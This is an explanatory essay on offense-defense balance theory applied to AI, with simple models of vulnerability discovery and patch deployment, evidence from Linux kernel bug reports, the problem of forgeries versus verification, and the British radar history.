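# Can defensive technologies stay ahead of offensive uses of AI?

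## What it means for defense to stay ahead

Artificial intelligence (AI) gives new abilities, often the same ones, to people who attack computers, institutions and populations and to the people who protect them. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) points out that pattern-recognition software can detect an intruder on a network, but can also help the intruder design an attack that evades detection. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, promotes "defensive acceleration", the effort to develop protective technologies faster, in the hope that they can stay ahead of offensive uses of AI. The Course Correct's essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* is otherwise skeptical of this program, but gives the case for it: if protection matures along with dangerous capabilities,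 a successful attack stays expensive and some would-be attackers never try.

Whether defense is ahead can vary by organization. A software company can find a flaw in its own product and fix it within a day, but the same flaw can stay open for a year at a hospital that runs the product if nobody there installs the fix.

A vulnerability is a mistake in software or hardware that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working program that turns a vulnerability into access or damage. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability, and it protects users only once they have installed it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers know about and the defender has not found or fixed, so the defender has had zero days to respond. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that it can use to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision.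 An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so its developer has no practical way to take it back.

### The offense-defense balance

The vocabulary for comparing attack with defense comes from the study of war. Most later work starts from a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, find two ways in Jervis's article to describe how easy attack is relative to defense. The first compares what each side gets for its money, and the second measures how much a side gains by moving first.

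Later authors turned the comparison of spending into a ratio. Sean Lynn-Jones, a security scholar at Harvard, gave a much-quoted example in 1995. If a state must invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a state that has put $1 million into its own defense, the offense-defense balance is 3:1. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed something very close in 1998: the cost of the forces that the attacker needs in order to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces that the defender has deployed. On both definitions a higher number means a harder attack. (Anyone who goes on to Garfinkel and Dafoe's paper will find the fraction upside down, with the defender's spending on top, so that a higher number there means an easier attack.)

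The two definitions differ on whether the ratio of attacker to defender spending can change as spending grows. On Lynn-Jones's definition the ratio is fixed, so if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender's $1 million, it must need $6 million to beat $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann tie the ratio to what the defender has actually deployed, so it can change as the defender spends more, a possibility that Garfinkel and Dafoe develop into a formal model. Garfinkel and Dafoe also object that both definitions treat success as certain and all-or-nothing. That may be adequate for the capture of a province, but it fits badly with a campaign of cyberattacks, which might, with some probability, disable some of a country's infrastructure. To allow for partial and uncertain success, the offense-defense balance can be defined as how much an attacker must spend, relative to a defender, to reach a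 given level of success in a given kind of conflict.

The claim that AI favors offense can mean that attacking is now easier than defending, or only that attacking has become easier than it was. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, holds that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he uses "offense dominant" for periods when conquest is easier than usual, though perhaps still harder than defense. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) also considers only change. It reports that scholars lean toward the view that offense has the advantage in cyberspace but have reached no consensus. One can ask how AI will shift the balance without settling which side has the advantage today. Starting with that question seems right for policy, because a defender already in a bad position still wants to know whether it is about to get worse.

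### Moving first, and telling weapons apart

Glaser and Kaufmann argued that first-strike advantage should be treated as a separate concept from the offense-defense balance, and Garfinkel and Dafoe agree. The two are still related, as Van Evera shows with a simple calculation. Suppose a surprise attack turns a state that was outnumbered two to one into one that outnumbers its enemy two to one. The surprise gains the state little if attackers need a three-to-one advantage to conquer, but it is enough to win the war if they need only one and a half to one. Striking first is therefore more tempting when offense is easier.

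How much first strikes matter depends on who is fighting. Rival states can choose between defending themselves and attacking each other, whereas a hospital can guard its records but won't raid a criminal gang. For rival states, The Course Correct multiplies two ratios of attack cost to defense cost, one for each direction of attack. In the essay's example, the invented state of Countryland must spend three times as much to attack its neighbor Nationplace as Nationplace spends to defend (3:1). Nationplace can attack Countryland for a sixth of what Countryland's defense costs (1:6). The product is 1:2, which favors offense. Although Countryland is bad at attacking, it is even worse at defending, so it too has a reason to strike early.

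A related question is whether anyone can tell offensive tools from defensive ones. A fortress is clearly defensive because it cannot cross a border, but computer tools are rarely so easy to classify. *The Offense-Defense Balance in Cyberspace*, by Huntley and Shives, applies both of Jervis's variables to cyber conflict, namely which side has the advantage and whether offense can be distinguished from defense. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) explains why this distinction is hard to see in cyber conflict. A state that enters a rival's network to learn what attacks are coming differs only in intent from a state preparing an attack, because the two do technically the same thing.

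A "dual-use" tool, one that serves both attackers and defenders, doesn't necessarily serve them equally. Slayton notes that a defender has complete access to its own computer system, while an attacker has only certain ways in. If both have the same program for finding vulnerabilities, the defender can run it on the whole system. The defender may also need to, since a single overlooked flaw can be enough for the attacker. Which side the tool helps more depends on whether the defender's greater access outweighs the risk of missing a flaw.

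### Whose balance, and for what

Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance, because each balance is specific to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. They observe that most histories of "the" balance are about European states trying to seize one another's territory.

The Course Correct uses invented countries to show how much the ratio can change with the attacker's goal or opponent, even when technology stays the same. Countryland faces a 3:1 ratio when it tries to take half of mountainous Nationplace. If it tries to take the whole country, Nationplace has to spread a small population along every approach, and the ratio drops to 1:1. If Countryland instead attacks a third state with a long, exposed coast, the ratio is 1:2, and attacking is cheaper than defending.

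Corsi and his co-authors say that the same AI system can favor offense in one application and defense in another, so there is no single verdict for AI. They also propose treating society as a whole as the defender and asking how the release of an AI model changes the threats and protections that society has. This suits cases in which the victims never entered a conflict with anybody. But society does not have one budget or one security team. It includes both the software company and the hospital, and an average over the two would hide the gap between them that an attacker looks for.

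### Two objections

Jack Levy, another political scientist, argued in 1984 that the notion of an offense-defense balance was too vague to be useful because writers had meant too many different things by it. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones 2001) reports a later version of this criticism, aimed at Van Evera, who counts military technology, doctrine, geography, social order and alliances as parts of the balance. Critics replied that nobody could measure all of these together, and that if the balance includes everything that makes conquest easy, the theory's main prediction, that easy conquest brings war, is close to true by definition. Talk about AI runs the same risk, because "defense has the advantage" cannot explain why defenders win if it just means that they have been winning.

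Lynn-Jones defends the approach but concedes a good deal. He advises scholars to accept that there are several balances rather than one, each with its own measure. He also describes a way to measure the narrow, technological balance. An army would stage the same exercise every year. The defending commander would get a fixed sum to spend on troops and weapons at current prices, and the attacking commander would get increasing sums until the attackers won an agreed share of the trials, say 70 or 90 percent. The sum they needed would be that year's balance. The standard would be arbitrary, like the basket of goods behind an inflation index, but one could still follow the trend.

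The idea looks more practical for software, where a tester can copy a network and attack the copies a hundred times, than for tank battles, which nobody is likely to run every year for this purpose. Lynn-Jones's own warning would still apply, because an exercise holds constant the things that vary most outside it, such as skill, organization and what leaders believe about the technology. So Levy's objection is a good one against sweeping statements about offense and defense, but it is much weaker against a ratio with a stated goal, a stated kind of conflict and two identifiable sides.

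Slayton's objection follows on from Lynn-Jones's warning. She accepts that complexity helps the attacker, because both sides hunt for vulnerabilities scattered at random through a system, and when there are very many, the defender is unlikely to find and patch every one before the attacker finds one. But the organizations that run the systems can check for common errors before they release a product, scan continually for vulnerabilities and keep their software up to date. She judges that the failures of cyber defense so far "have largely been failures of management", and that offense has looked strong partly because its goals were simple.

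Slayton's main evidence in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* is Stuxnet, the sabotage program that the United States and Israel directed at Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities. To damage centrifuges without anyone noticing, the attackers needed to understand the centrifuges as well as the computers, and engineers pass on much of their knowledge about centrifuges without writing it down. Slayton estimates that the operation probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the Iranian program by less than three months. But she insists that any measurement of the balance also include what each side stands to gain. Iran's program mattered so much to both sides that its value far exceeded their costs, so a determined attacker may accept spending more than the defender.

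The Stuxnet figures come from one case, between governments, and predate the AI systems now in question. Slayton also finds that skilled labor dominated the costs on both sides. AI agents that do skilled work could change that cost for attackers and defenders alike, so the figures are a poor guide to today's costs. The argument about organizations holds up better. *Deception and Detection*, an article in the journal *International Security*, argues that cyber defense has more to gain from AI automation than offense has. Even if that is correct, a hospital gains nothing from automated defense until somebody there buys it, sets it up and acts on its warnings. A cost ratio is still meaningful despite Slayton's objection, but only as a fact about particular organizations using a technology. The software company and the hospital may have very different ratios against the same attacker.

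### A working test

A balance is a kind of price, and a favorable price helps only those who buy. A defender with a 3:1 advantage who spends almost nothing is still cheap to defeat. To say that defense stays ahead is to say something about outcomes, and a test for it needs three parts. At the time when attackers can use a capability at scale:

1. the matching defense exists;
2. the people who need the defense have widely deployed it;
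3. the defense keeps harm from rising.

The deadline for defenders is when attackers use the capability "at scale", so a laboratory demonstration or one gifted team of attackers does not yet make them late. Harm here means the total across the whole domain, compared with its level before attackers had the capability.

In the hospital example, the company has released a patch, so a defense exists, but the hospital has not installed it. If many other users are in the same position, defense fails the second part of the test, however quickly the company worked. If no attacker targets any of them that year, harm does not rise, but it would be odd to say that defense was ahead when they were only lucky. The test therefore cannot rely on harm figures alone.

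A defense can also be in place but only divert the attacker. Between the world wars, France built the Maginot Line, a string of fortifications along part of its eastern border. The line existed and French troops manned it, so France met the first two parts of the test. But the line did not extend along the border with Belgium, partly because of cost, as Garfinkel and Dafoe recount, and France failed the third part when the German plan of 1940 exploited the gap.

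The Course Correct gives a more far-fetched example, in which Countryland walls itself off and becomes much harder for Nationplace to invade. A third state has long held biological weapons but has not used them for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls reduce that danger, so they make a biological attack on Countryland more attractive. The balance between offense and defense has improved for invasion but become much worse for biological weapons, and The Course Correct says there is no settled way to add the two up. Harm is somewhat easier to add up, at least where people count deaths or money in the same way.

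Defenses that push attackers toward other targets can still reduce total harm. If better security at banks drives thieves to targets where they steal less, total losses fall. But if the thieves move to hospitals and losses rise, defense as a whole has fallen behind, even though the banks are safer. The assessment also depends heavily on how broadly the domain is defined. If thieves give up on software attacks and start phoning people with cloned voices, the figures for software security will improve, while the new victims will be counted in other statistics.

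## Why growing capability can help attackers first and defenders later

Attackers and defenders often improve at the same time, because they can use the same tools. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that equal improvements need not cancel out. When both sides invest more, the attacker tends to gain at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. If AI follows this pattern, early damage is poor evidence about who will win in the end, and defenders may have some bad years first even if their long-run prospects are good.

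The argument applies to changes in quantity rather than to new kinds of weapon, a distinction that Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, take from the political scientist Samuel Huntington. The first dreadnought battleships were a new kind of weapon, while the later race between England and Germany to build more of them changed only the quantity. The effects of new kinds of weapon are hard to forecast because people work out the tactics by trial and error. An AI tool that finds far more software flaws of familiar kinds is mostly a change in quantity, so there is some hope of predicting whom it will help.

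### The arithmetic of finding flaws

Suppose that a piece of software contains N vulnerabilities. An attacker spends effort A looking for them and a defender spends effort D, in units chosen so that one unit finds one flaw on average. "The defender" is everyone with an interest in fixing the software, taken together. The attacker wants zero-days, which here means flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not. The expected number is

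min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which cannot exceed N, and the rest is the share of all flaws the defender has missed. Multiplying the two is correct if the sides search independently, because each flaw the attacker finds is then as likely as any other to be one the defender missed.

Suppose there are ten flaws and both sides spend the same effort x. At x = 1 the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days, because the defender has probably found a different flaw. The expected number peaks at 2.5 when x = 5. At x = 8 the attacker knows of eight flaws instead of five, but the defender has found most of the same ones, so the number falls to 1.6, and at x = 10 it is zero.

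The formula also gives the offense-defense balance, which is the attacker's necessary spending relative to the defender's. To expect one zero-day, an attacker needs about 1.1 units of effort against a defender who spends 1. Against a defender who spends 5, the attacker needs 2 units, or only 0.4 for each unit of defense. Against a defender who spends 9, the attacker needs the full 10, or about 1.1 for each unit again, and if the defender spends more than that, no amount of effort is enough. An attacker who always spends twice as much as the defender can expect 5 zero-days at the peak, but none once the defender has found all ten flaws. In the long run, the outcome in this model depends on the defender's effort relative to the number of flaws, and the attacker's budget no longer matters.

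### Four conditions that produce the pattern

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, and they explain the resemblance with a more general model. An attacker has a number of possible points of attack. Both sides spread their resources over these points, each point has its own local outcome, and the local outcomes add up to the success of the whole attack. Four conditions are together enough to produce offensive-then-defensive scaling, though the pattern can also arise without them:

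1. Local defense superiority: where the defender covers a point as fully as possible, an attack there achieves almost nothing.
2. Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can cover every point fully.
3. Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a point where its coverage far exceeds the defender's.
4. Aggregative success: the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at even one.

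The third and fourth conditions make the curve rise, and the others bring it back down. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model, a border has ten points, and an attacker needs twice the defender's force at a point to break through. The largest force that fits at one point is 1. If each side has a total force of 1, the attacker masses all of it at one point, while the defender, not knowing where the attack will come, spreads a tenth to each. The defender's tenth cancels two tenths of the attack, so 0.8 gets through. The amount that gets through rises to 1.2 when each side has a total force of 2, falls back to 0.8 at 4, and reaches zero at 5, because the defender then has 0.5 at each point, which is enough to stop an attacking force of 1.

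In missile attacks on a warship, growth in the number of missiles on both sides probably favors the attacker throughout, instead of eventually helping the defender. If each defensive missile has an even chance of destroying its target, and every attacking missile that survives hits the ship, ten missiles against ten produce five hits on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce fifty. The defender could reverse this only by filling the air around the ship so densely that nothing got through, but its own missiles would get in one another's way long before that. Garfinkel and Dafoe are less sure that growth always favors the attacker with swarms of armed drones, because defending drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

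For software, the model behind local defense superiority counts a flaw that both sides have found as a win for the defender, which is reasonable only if defenders fix the flaws they know about. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave this assumption implicit, but it matters more than the three simplifying assumptions they state: nobody adds new flaws, the two sides find flaws independently, and effort uncovers flaws at a constant rate until none are left.

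### Whether the flaws run out

Programmers constantly add flaws through new features, updates and changed settings. In *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, Faghani (2026) models undiscovered vulnerabilities as a pool that grows with new code and shrinks with discovery. Searchers would eventually find every vulnerability if no new ones were added, but continued additions can keep defenders under pressure indefinitely.

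The advantage can still shift to the defender if it keeps finding flaws faster than programmers add them, a condition Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge. The defender can also search code before release, when outside attackers usually have no copy, though Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves this out. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin expects developers to search this way routinely with AI, so that most new code ships with few vulnerabilities.

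The assumption of constant returns to effort is more doubtful. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) collects research on how discovery slows as a search goes on. After t days, the discovery rate is roughly proportional to 1/t^k, where a larger k means a faster slowdown. The paper uses k = 3 for basic fuzzing, which floods a program with varied inputs until something breaks, and a k of about 0.4 for a large group of people working separately.

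The dividing line is k = 1. Above it, the total number of discoveries approaches a limit, and a faster tool reaches the same limit sooner. At k = 3, by the end of day ten a tool has made 99 percent of the discoveries it will ever make after the first day. Below the line, the total keeps growing, and at k = 0.4 each doubling of the search time raises it by about half. No real program has infinitely many flaws, but with a large enough supply the total grows this way for years. Lohn and Jackson concluded that tools that are only faster would help defenders, while tools that keep finding new flaws, as people do, might do more harm than good.

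On that reasoning, the creativity of current AI models should worry defenders, but Chauvin is more hopeful. In the past, attackers and defenders each examined a small part of a huge amount of code and rarely looked at the same parts, which Chauvin calls sparse sampling. AI makes dense sampling possible because it can go through whole programs cheaply. Chauvin estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, together with earlier tools, found perhaps 70 to 80 percent of the severe vulnerabilities in the programs it reviewed. Chauvin thinks most severe flaws are simple to spot once somebody reads the right code, with exceptions such as timing errors and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. If that is right, those programs are past the halfway point, after which growing capability helps defenders. But Chauvin offers the figure as a best guess and says the opposite view is also reasonable.

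The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, does not appear to be running out of vulnerabilities yet. TechSpot (2026) reports that developers now fix nearly 2,000 per kernel release, after several years at roughly 500. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* raises the possibility of a "discovery boom", in which AI models find flaws that have accumulated over years. The Linux figures could reflect either the start of such a boom or an endless supply of flaws. Telling which will require seeing whether the count falls when newer models search the same code.

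### When both sides find the same flaws

Assuming that the two sides find flaws independently is pessimistic for the defender. Suppose that three of the ten flaws are easy enough that both sides always find them, and that each side finds two more at random among the other seven. The attacker then expects about 1.4 zero-days (2 × 5/7), compared with 2.5 in the independent model for the same effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that automated tools might make discoveries overlap more than human work does, and that this would favor the defender.

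Linux developers have since seen many cases of different people reporting the same bug. Willy Tarreau, a software developer who follows the kernel's security list, says that every day he now sees two people find the same bug, possibly with different tools, which he calls "something that never happened before" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The kernel maintainer Greg KH (2026) writes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that different groups report the same issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Another contributor to that thread (oss-security, 2026) disagrees, having reported a dozen or so flaws to one major project without anyone calling them duplicates. However, one person's reports to a single project are weak evidence against the maintainers, who see the reports everyone sends.

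When their searches are correlated, the attacker and defender can find many of the same flaws in the kernel while many others remain unfound. If the searches were independent, the share of the attacker's finds that the defender also had would equal the share of all flaws the defender had found. In the example with three easy flaws, about 70 percent of the attacker's finds are duplicates, even though each side has found only half of the flaws.

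These duplicates also all come from people who report what they find, and attackers have a reason to look elsewhere. Chauvin notes that attackers already concentrate on code that defenders' fuzzing tools do not reach, and they could try something similar with AI, for instance by using a different model or unusual instructions. So the overlap between the bugs attackers and defenders find is probably greater than when people searched by hand, but smaller than the overlap among bug reporters.

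### When found flaws stay open

Suppose now that the defender fixes only a share p of the flaws it finds. The formula for equal effort becomes

x(N − px) / N

This calculation extends Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula and is not in their article. Here, a zero-day is any flaw that the attacker knows about and the defender has not fixed, even if the defender also knows about it. The number of zero-days peaks at x = N/(2p), so the less the defender fixes, the later the number starts to fall. If p is one half or less, the number keeps rising until both sides have found every flaw. At that point N(1 − p) zero-days remain, and more searching by either side does not change that number.

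| Effort by each side, with ten flaws | All found flaws fixed | 80% fixed | 50% fixed | 40% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

The columns can describe different organizations that use the same product. A software company that repairs every flaw on its own servers is in the first column. A hospital that installs only 40 percent of the fixes is in the last column, where the situation keeps getting worse as both sides' tools improve.

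Correlated discovery makes this problem easier to see. If both sides find exactly the same flaws, the attacker can use only those the defender has not repaired, which is x(1 − p). This number is lower than under independence at every stage before the last, but it rises steadily with x, with no turning point, because all of the remaining danger comes from unfinished repairs.

A published patch can even help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. So p has to count only the fixes that users have installed. Lohn and Jackson estimated that if AI could write both exploits and patches instantly but installation got no faster, 30 percent more systems would be exposed after a hundred days than without either technology. In the same model, making installation five times faster cut peak exposure by about 25 percent, while removing all delay in writing patches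 cut it by only about 13 percent. The model and its data predate current AI, but the reasoning doesn't depend on how fast anyone finds flaws. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* likewise argues that the constraints are now confirming reports, maintainers' capacity and users' ability to absorb patches, rather than finding flaws.

The share p can also fall as discovery speeds up, because repair teams have limited hours. In Faghani's model, the backlog of known flaws grows whenever valid reports arrive faster than the team can handle them. An overloaded team also gets worse at identifying the urgent ones. Faghani simulated 260 connected systems with discovery at eight times its normal rate. Doubling repair capacity left a risk score of 0.66, while weakening the connections between systems by 60 percent left a score of 0.83. The settings are invented, so only the order of the results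 means much.

In the main model of *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026), attackers who exploit a flaw attract more attackers until somebody patches it. The average number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their spare patching capacity (what is left after keeping up with new flaws) both exceed the growth rate of the attacking crowd. If either is too low, a few flaws stay open so long and attract so many attacks that the average becomes infinite.

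In this model, security can worsen even when attackers and defenders speed up equally. The crowd's growth rate is the rate at which active attackers attract others minus the rate at which they leave. If attackers attract 3 others a week and leave at a rate of 2.5, the growth rate is 0.5. If AI doubles the rate of attraction and leaves the departure rate alone, growth rises sevenfold to 3.5, and a defender who has only doubled its own speed can go from well ahead to far behind. This result assumes that interest in a flaw keeps generating more interest indefinitely. In a variant in which interest fades, the average stays finite. In both versions, a defender whose total speed is fixed does best when the discovery rate equals the spare patching capacity, so one that has focused mostly on discovery should put additional effort into patching.

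### Holes and forgeries

Defense involves more than finding flaws. Of four simplified cases from the economics of conflict, two are about flaws and two are about forgeries.

In the first case, defenders can close a hole for good once they find it. If AI makes holes easier for everyone to find, defenders benefit because the holes run out, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model. In the second case, defenders can only watch the holes. A guard force that can watch three doors does well in a building with three doors, but if better searching reveals ten ways in, seven are unguarded, and the attacker has gained from a discovery that both sides made. The same is true of known flaws in a device that nobody can update. A hospital that has to leave an old machine running can monitor it for intruders, but each further flaw is one more thing to monitor.

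In the other two cases the attacker presents an item and the defender must decide whether to accept it. Sometimes the defender can verify the item itself. A jeweler buying a gold ring, for example, can test the metal. Better tests favor the defender, because only real gold can pass a perfect test, however skilled the faker. At other times the defender needs to know about the item's past but can only examine its appearance. A museum buying a letter attributed to Abraham Lincoln wants to know whether he wrote it, and its examiners can look for mistakes in the paper, ink and handwriting. Better methods of examination favor a forger who also has them, because the forger can find and correct those mistakes first, until nothing in the letter distinguishes it from a real one.

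These last two cases are not always easy to separate, because an imperfect forgery leaves traces, and examining it can work as long as forgers are careless or behind. But in the long run the two cases lead to opposite results. Platforms that use AI to moderate content already see a similar difference. According to Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression*, the tools do fairly well when the image or text itself settles the matter, as with nudity, and much worse when the answer depends on outside context, as with misinformation or a person's identity.

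### What the models predict

The number of software flaws that attackers can use should rise for a time and then decline where developers search their code before release and updates install automatically, but it should rise and stay high where organizations install less than half of the fixes. If each new generation of models kept finding as many severe flaws as the last in code that earlier models had already searched, that would be evidence against the predicted decline.

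The models don't include dates, but some observers offer them. Chauvin expects a bumpy transition in 2026 and 2027. Schneier, in *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance*, relays a forecast that attackers will lead for three to five years, and for longer against weaker teams. Miessler expects defenders to benefit later for a different reason: they will eventually be able to give AI more inside knowledge of their own systems.

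Harm may also depend only loosely on the number of usable flaws. Chauvin compares the roughly 4,000 vulnerabilities rated critical in 2025 with the 240 or so that the US cybersecurity agency added that year to its list of flaws that attackers are actually using, and attributes the gap mostly to attackers' lack of time. If so, AI that saves attackers time could increase harm even as the number of usable flaws falls. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* points out that other attackers hold back because they fear retaliation, and more capability would not change that. Attackers also respond to defenses. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) describes work in which one organization's investment in AI defense leads the attacker to target another instead.

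A company that makes DNA to order can read the exact sequence before making anything. To the extent that the sequence alone shows whether the material is dangerous, screening is a case of verification, and better AI should help the screeners. But the company can't confirm a customer's identity or purpose from the order alone, so checks on customers should become less reliable as AI makes convincing paperwork easier to produce. Customers can also choose among suppliers, so an attacker can use one that does not screen, however good the software is at the others. Customer checks and suppliers that do not screen are therefore likely to be weaker points than sequence comparison.

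A photograph's pixels can't prove that the scene in it took place, so detectors that judge images, audio or video by appearance should lose ground as generators improve, even if they are accurate in early tests. A signed provenance record instead gives people a signature to check, which a forger can't produce without the signer's key or a way to misuse it. The signature shows who vouches for the picture, but not whether that person is honest. Public Knowledge's *A Policy Primer for Free Expression and Content Moderation, Part IV* favors provenance on the grounds that focusing on catching fakes makes those that slip through more powerful. Provenance will probably remain useful longer than detection, but only where honest publishers attach records and audiences look for them. As long as most genuine pictures carry no record, a missing record is little evidence that a picture is fake.

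AI chips are physical goods that can change hands after sale, so a government that restricts who may have them is mostly watching for smuggling routes. It has a limited number of inspectors, and smugglers can look for new routes. Enforcement will probably fall behind as the routes multiply, unless chips can provide reliable proof of their location, which would let the government verify where they are instead of watching every route.

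Model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model, are harder to protect because one successful theft is enough and nobody can take the copy back. The chance that the thief has at least one zero-day therefore matters much more than the average number. If each side finds exactly x of ten flaws, that chance is 90 percent at x = 1, over 99 percent at x = 5, about 98 percent at x = 8 and still 90 percent at x = 9. It reaches zero only at x = 10. The defender is hardly safer when both sides have found nine flaws than when both have found one. Separate layers of protection greatly improve these odds. If a thief needs an open flaw in each of three layers, the defender can stop the theft by closing every flaw in just one of them.

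## Historical cases in which defense lagged or caught up

If growing capability helps attackers first, defenders should also have fared badly for some years as earlier technologies advanced. Maxwell Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, looks for such periods in the historical record and finds little sign of them.

### The argument that the balance is stable

Tabarrok notes that the cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, and the cost of sequencing a human genome about a million-fold. People in the 1970s would probably have expected disaster if they had known that lone criminals would one day have more computing power than IBM had ever produced. Yet cyberattacks persist but have not overwhelmed the internet, and biological attacks have not become noticeably more frequent or damaging. War deaths per capita varied widely between 1400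 and 2013 but show almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords to airstrikes. Tabarrok concludes that the burden of proof is on anyone who expects AI to upset the balance between offense and defense.

His explanation, which he calls underdeveloped, is that attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and hackers need good security of their own. Both sides use each new technology to attack and to defend, so a tool that makes attacking easier doesn't necessarily change who is stronger. The essay *a theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* adds that the more a new weapon threatens, the more its targets can afford to spend against it. If $10,000 worth of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will buy any countermeasure that costs less than its carriers are worth.

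Even if this second argument is right, harm can stay stable while the offense-defense balance changes greatly. A navy that has to buy expensive countermeasures against cheap drones, for example, faces a worse cost ratio than before and keeps harm level only by paying more. Harm can also stay level because people expose less to attack. If banks could not protect online accounts, fewer people would have them, and the losses might look just as modest.

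Cullen (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, makes a similar complaint about war deaths. A worldwide total does not measure the balance between any two opponents, and a strong defense can raise the death toll by prolonging a war, as in the First World War. Cullen suggests looking at territory instead. Four states now control about 30 percent of the world's land, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that conquest has never been worthwhile.

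Averages can also hide harmful transitions. Tabarrok's graph uses a logarithmic scale, on which a hundredfold rise in deaths looks like a modest bump. One commenter on his article, johnburidan, accepts that an equilibrium exists but asks how long it takes to arrive and "what mischief is caused in the meantime", and says logistics gave the Mongols a 60-year advantage. Vasco Grilo, replying to Cullen, also quotes a 2018 analysis which found that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. Data that noisy could hide a considerable shift in either direction, so the lack of a trend is weak evidence for stability.

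Some losses are also permanent. A conquered people is not helped when its conqueror later has to defend itself, and Cullen points out that an attacker who expects a brief advantage has a reason to hurry. The record of smaller disasters also favors survivors, because a list of today's states leaves out the ones that lost. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people systematically underestimate how often catastrophes that destroy all observers occur, because nobody is left to record them. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) disputes that this produces a bias.

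Another commenter, Wei Dai, made the most damaging reply to Tabarrok's explanation, which is that someone who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon is not also a defender, so the need to do both doesn't restrain them. The explanation fits rival states fairly well and may fit criminal gangs, but it doesn't fit the biological attackers people worry about most.

NDU Press (2021), the publisher of the US National Defense University, describes the same history as a "constantly shifting balance" at the level of battlefield tactics. The tactical balance can keep shifting while death rates stay flat over six centuries. Tabarrok has a good case against predictions of permanent collapse, but his evidence cannot show how long a hospital or bank will have to wait for a defense or how much harm it will suffer in the meantime. Individual cases can show both. In the six that follow, the lag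 is the time between when attackers could use a capability at scale and when most of those at risk had a working defense.

### Bombers and radar

On November 10, 1932, Stanley Baldwin, a former and future British prime minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". He argued that the sky around a large town is too big to guard, according to the text reprinted in CSIS's *A Fear for the Future* (2020). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2008) calls the speech widely misunderstood and notes that the debate was about disarmament. Politicians on both sides soon accepted the claim. In a later debate described in Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019), Baldwin cited it as proof that Britain needed as many aircraft as its rivals, while Labour thought it proved that such an arms race was futile.

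Baldwin had good reasons to doubt air defense in 1932. According to *Disarmament and Rearmament*, a chapter of the British official history, bombers had doubled their speed since 1918, so fighters would have to take off while the raiders were still out at sea, where nobody could detect them. Engineers tried to detect aircraft earlier with huge concrete mirrors that focused the sound of their engines, but the results were disappointing. Without earlier warning, the air force would have had to keep fighters in the air whenever danger threatened, which would soon have exhausted the squadrons.

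The solution, radar, came from an inquiry into whether radio waves could disable an aircraft. An Air Ministry official put the question to the physicist Robert Watson-Watt in January 1935, and he replied that they could not, but that they might locate one. On February 26 his team flew an aircraft through the beam of an ordinary radio station and picked up echoes from up to eight miles away. By July an experimental station was detecting aircraft at 35 miles or more, and the government planned a chain of about twenty stations along the coast.

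Construction went slowly, and in the summer of 1937 only one radar station worked properly. The Air Ministry had meant to finish the first five stations before starting the rest. It calculated that this would delay the whole chain until at least the spring of 1940, so it got the Treasury's approval to build them all at once. Meanwhile, the air force designed a system for using radar reports to direct its fighters, and trained people to run it. The first heavy attacks came 66 months after the February experiment.

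Britain's defenses against daylight bombing were ready in time for the Battle of Britain. The Fighter Command despatch on the battle, published in the British government's official journal, The Gazette, records that the Germans stopped trying to force heavy bomber formations through because of "the shattering losses incurred". The official history, *The Defense of the United Kingdom* (Collier, 1957), concludes that this victory took away Hitler's option of invading. The defenders had also been fortunate. Londoners expected devastating raids on the first day of the war in September 1939, but the history's opening chapter, *Retrenchment and Air Defence*, finds that Germany had no plan for an immediate assault on the city.

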